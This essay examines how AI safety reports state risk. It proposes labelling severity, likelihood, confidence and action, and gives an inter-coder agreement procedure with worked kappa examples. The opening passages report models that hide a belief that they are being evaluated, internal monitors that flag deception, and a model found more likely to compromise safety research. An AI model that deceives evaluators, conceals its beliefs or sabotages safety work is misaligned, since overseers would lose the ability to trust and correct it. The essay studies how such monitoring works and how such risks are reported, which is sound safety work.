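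Training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so a description could contain a false detail and still let the second copy rebuild the activity well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also had automated investigators examine a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and those given the tool did better than those without it. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because the researchers knew the right answer. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. They nevertheless write in their abstract that Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview defines this kind of unstated belief more cautiously, as a case where such methods "suggest" that the model thinks it is being evaluated.

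In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from seeking a complete account of how models work towards safety uses within about 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already help Anthropic with monitoring, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

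An unreliable monitor can still be valuable as a second check. If people reading a model's text catch 90 of every 100 serious problems, and an internal monitor catches half of the remaining ten, five get through. The internal monitor alone might miss 50. This assumes that the monitor works as well on the problems readers miss as on problems in general, but the ones readers miss may be the hardest to catch by any method.

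A deception flag from such a monitor is a reason to read the transcript, but the number of flags is very weak evidence of how often a model deceives anyone. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Among 100,000 transcripts that resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about 1,000 even if the model had done nothing wrong in any of them. Anthropic's software then discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

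### No common label for the evidence

Interpretability researchers have no widely used scale for the strength of evidence, such as the four levels of certainty that medical panels attach to their findings. Some authors write their own warnings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool under a notice that readers should treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Cammarata calls his essay a "working hypothesis". Such warnings are honest and easy to understand, but they cover a whole document and don't show which of its claims are weak. They are also lost when someone quotes a single result.

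*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy organisation Institute for Security and Technology, says that Anthropic's tools "surfaced features related to concealment, strategic manipulation" and attempts to avoid suspicion. The wording is accurate, but a policymaker can't tell from it that "strategic manipulation" is a researcher's name for a pattern of numbers, or how well anyone has tested that name.

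Until there is a common scale, an author can describe the state of the evidence in the claim itself. The roleplay finding might then read: "A feature that also responds to fraud was active in three published examples of roleplay. We don't know how often this happens or what effect it has on behaviour, and 'assumed identity' may describe the feature better than 'deception'." This is longer than "the model confuses roleplay with deception", but anyone who copies it will include the doubts.

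## Counting merged claims in a document and rewriting them

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI safety documents merge severity with confidence. Researchers have counted related things, such as how many reports list their limitations and how many safety tests grade harm by severity. Their results suggest that authors usually admit some uncertainty but seldom say how much, and that few grade severity.

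### What researchers have counted

STREAM is a checklist for reporting how a model did on standard sets of questions about chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows the checklist explains which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, gives a measure of uncertainty for each score, and describes the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion.

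Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No company stated conditions that would falsify its conclusions, printed an example question, or fully described how its testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

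The figure of 16 makes the reports look better than they were, because it combines the best parts of all three. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 that applied.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was better at virology.

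These gaps make it hard to judge how much confidence a conclusion deserves, but they aren't the same as merging stakes with certainty. No STREAM criterion covers the scale of the harm, so a developer could meet all of them and still write only that a model is "high risk". The sample is also tiny, and Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time. Two of the researchers assessed most of the tests separately before all three settled the differences, which is good practice for any such count.

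*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, found a similar pattern. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine points, and the average score was 0.86. Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, but only eight did so thoroughly, and only 12 stated any assumptions. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed the work. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that a single document is a poor guide to a developer's habits.

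Research papers also tend to discuss uncertainty without measuring it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found a real discussion of limits or remaining risk in nine of ten papers on alignment. But in a separate audit of eight influential papers, all eight scored zero for structured accounting of uncertainty, such as listing unknowns and estimating their size. Both samples are small, and one person did most of the coding.

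Safety tests address severity less often than uncertainty. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 198 came with an acknowledgement of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels. Most sets relied on the share of answers that passed or failed, so an insult and bomb instructions could each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative.

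Company policies have the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. No company published severity or probability scores for its risk scenarios, and none combined the two to define how much risk it would accept. Separate ratings evidently don't guarantee a good policy, because Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms in words, from low to very high, and its policy still scored lowest overall.

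Two close readings show how a reassuring label can hide a worrying result, though neither includes a count. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concludes that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". For example, British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The summary gives no starting rate, so the increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

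For *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), Samadi read eight documents that companies had published with new models. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium" because its highest category score, for persuasion, was medium. Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the threshold and test behind it.

### Counting terms in climate reports

Climate science offers a better model for a count, because the IPCC publishes a fixed list of terms for uncertainty. In the summaries of its three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of all uncertainty terms. Grades for evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Low-certainty findings were also rarer in the summaries. In interviews, authors attributed this to limited space and to governments wanting to hear what scientists knew,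 not what they didn't know.

Anyone counting claims in a system card should code the summary and the body separately, because the body may contain many caveats that most readers will never see.

Counting words has limits, though. One IPCC chapter says that changes in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently using "likely" in the everyday sense, without assigning a probability. AI developers don't even share a list of terms, so a coder has to read each claim and decide what it states.

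### A procedure for two coders

A count of merged claims in AI documents could follow these steps:

1. Choose the documents by a rule before reading them, for example every system card that three named developers published in one year. Otherwise the striking cases will crowd out the ordinary ones.
2. List the claims, so that both coders judge the same ones.
3. For each claim, record whether the author states severity, likelihood, confidence and action. Note whether each appears beside the claim, elsewhere in the document or only in another document.
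4. Have two people code the whole list without consulting each other.
5. Measure their agreement, then let them discuss the differences. Publish the original codes as well as the final ones.

Deciding what counts as a claim can be hard. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable rule for research papers. It counts a statement as a claim if researchers use it to argue that a company should release a model, that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. A test score alone doesn't count, but "this score shows that the model is safe to release" does. The paper also proposes that researchers submit a "claim inventory" listing each claim with its scope and evidence, which would do the coders' second step. For threat assessments, the rule would also have to include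 statements about what attackers will do.

The coders then need examples of what to accept.

| Label | Accept | Don't accept |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "At least a thousand deaths" | "Serious harm" |
| Likelihood | "About 2% within a year", or "unlikely" on a named scale | "Could", "cannot rule out" |
| Confidence | "Low confidence, because we ran only one test" | "We believe" |
| Action | "We have restricted access to the model" | "Caution is warranted" |

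Anyone counting merged claims also needs a rule for what qualifies as merged. A broad rule counts every claim that leaves severity or confidence unclear, even if the author just omitted one. A narrow rule counts only claims in which one label stands for several judgements, as "high risk" often does. The two rules can give very different counts, so reporting both is useful.

### Measuring agreement

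Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, judge 50 claims and get these invented results:

| | Ben: merged | Ben: not merged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: merged | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Ana: not merged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

They agree on 40 claims, or 80%. But they would agree on some claims even if they were guessing. Ana calls 60% of the claims merged and Ben 56%, so if their choices were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

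0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.512

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben agree moderately well, but they should probably clarify their rules and try again on new claims. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of about 0.87 to 0.90 for two reviewers who sorted 730 recommendations from research papers, so careful coders can do considerably better. Navaie reports 0.79, but from only 24 double-coded scores and with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

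Percentage agreement alone can mislead when nearly every claim falls into one category. Suppose Ana and Ben rated 50 claims. Both called 40 of them merged, and each called five merged that the other did not. They would agree on 80% of the claims, but there would be no claim that both called not merged. Because each called 90% of the claims merged, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would be about −0.11.

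In the first example, Ana and Ben should also report the share of merged claims as a range, from 48% (the 24 claims that both called merged) to 68% (the 34 that at least one called merged). Fifty claims from five system cards would be weaker evidence about the field than fifty from fifty cards, because a team tends to repeat its own phrasing.

Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right, because two specialists may both find a meaning in "ASL-3" that an ordinary reader can't. To check, researchers could show a sample of the claims to people outside the field and ask them how bad the feared outcome is and how good the evidence is. If their answers vary widely, or nobody can answer, the claim is merged for those readers, whatever the coders decided.

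### Eleven claims as an illustration

The next table applies the procedure to the six key judgements in the British cyber assessment of May 2025 and to five other conclusions. Four appeared in earlier sections. The fifth comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which reports that some developers have "not been able to rule out" harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities.

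| Claim | Severity | Likelihood | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six British judgements on AI and cyber attacks | None of 6 | 6 of 6 | None of 6 | None of 6 |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology | In another document | No | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is "very low, but not completely negligible" | Partly | In words, without a scale | For the premises only | No |
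| Five Eyes agencies: "The timeline is not years, it is months" | No | No | No | Elsewhere in the document |
| Singapore Consensus on what developers can't rule out | No | No | Partly | No |

All eleven claims count as merged under the broad rule, though the ChatGPT agent claim is borderline. OpenAI defines severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, and "no definitive evidence" gives some indication of confidence. A coder who accepted both points would not count the claim as merged.

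The count falls to two under the narrow rule, for the labels "High" and "very low". A coder might add the two "rule out" statements, which readers can mistake for estimates of likelihood. None of the British judgements qualifies, because no reader should mistake "highly likely" for a measure of damage.

The share of merged claims therefore ranges from 2 in 11 to 11 in 11, depending on the rule. Neither figure is an estimate for the field, because six of the claims come from one document, the other five were chosen because they had already proved troublesome, and no second coder has checked the entries.

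The two rules are useful mainly because they lead to different repairs. The British authors could keep their whole text and add one sentence on harm and another on confidence. OpenAI would have to state separately what level of ability "High" means and how sure it is that the model has that ability.

British analysts would probably dispute the action column, because two of their judgements call some form of defence important or critical, which is close to advice. A strict coder records no action because neither judgement tells anyone what to do, but a more generous coder could reasonably disagree. The instructions should include a rule for such cases before the counting starts.

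### Rewriting one claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a typical conclusion from a developer's risk summary: "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To rewrite it, suppose the evaluation consisted of 40 failed attempts by the model to take control of a simulated water plant. The other details below are also invented.

The team labels severity first, because it can't assign the other labels without a definite outcome. "Critical infrastructure" covers power stations, hospitals, railways and much else, but the developer tested only a water plant. So the claim should cover only water, and the developer should say it hasn't tested the rest. The team defines the outcome as an attack that cuts off water to at least 100,000 people for a day or more.

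Next, the team has to say how likely it is that somebody will use the model to do this within a year of its release. Somebody suggests "unlikely", since the model failed every time. But if the model's true success rate were 7%, it would still fail 40 times in a row about one time in twenty. And if 20 hostile groups each made one attempt at that rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

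1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

The true rate may be far lower, and perhaps no group will try, but the developer has no evidence on either point. The test therefore can't support "unlikely" or "low risk". Nobody had noticed this while the claim was a single phrase, so the exercise is worth doing even if the longer version is never published.

The team then rates its confidence as "low" and gives reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues list the usual gaps behind this kind of claim: vague methods, no independent access, and testers who all work for the developer. The simulation here was also much simpler than a real plant.

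The action comes last and gets its own sentence, so that a firm precaution doesn't look like a firm finding. The result reads:

"We do not know how likely it is that someone will use this model to cut off water to 100,000 people for a day or more within a year of its release. The model failed in all 40 attempts to take control of a simulated water plant. We have low confidence that it would also fail against a real plant, because the simulation was simple and only our own staff ran the tests. We have therefore blocked requests to attack industrial systems, and an outside laboratory will repeat the tests."

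The developer now claims less. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar limit on claims whose evidence is too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers. Authors could still mention such a claim as context, but could no longer use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

### What the labels cost

The original claim has 10 words and the new one has 88. If a developer rewrote 40 conclusions this way, the document would grow by about 3,100 words, or about six pages at 500 words a page. That is a small addition to a document like the Claude 4 system card, which Samadi says is 124 pages long, but it is three times the length of a two-page summary.

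Added length also reduces clarity. Samadi notes of a long safety report by Meta that "comprehensiveness can produce confidence" before the reader has understood the limits of the evidence. A busy official may read only the first sentence of the new version, or take "we do not know" as an admission of great danger. The developer can save space by defining its severity levels once, at the front, and writing out the labels only for conclusions that somebody might act on. In a summary, the water claim could shrink to 22 words: "We don't know how likely an attack on water supplies is. The model failed in all 40 attempts on a simple simulation." This version omits the scale of the harm and the precautions, but it claims no more than the test supports.

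Labels may also change which claims get published. A team that has to print "low confidence" beside a finding may prefer to leave it out, as IPCC authors tend to do in their summaries. An AI developer's findings with the weakest evidence may well concern the worst outcomes. The developer could guard against such omissions by deciding in advance to keep any outcome above a certain severity in the summary, however weak the evidence.
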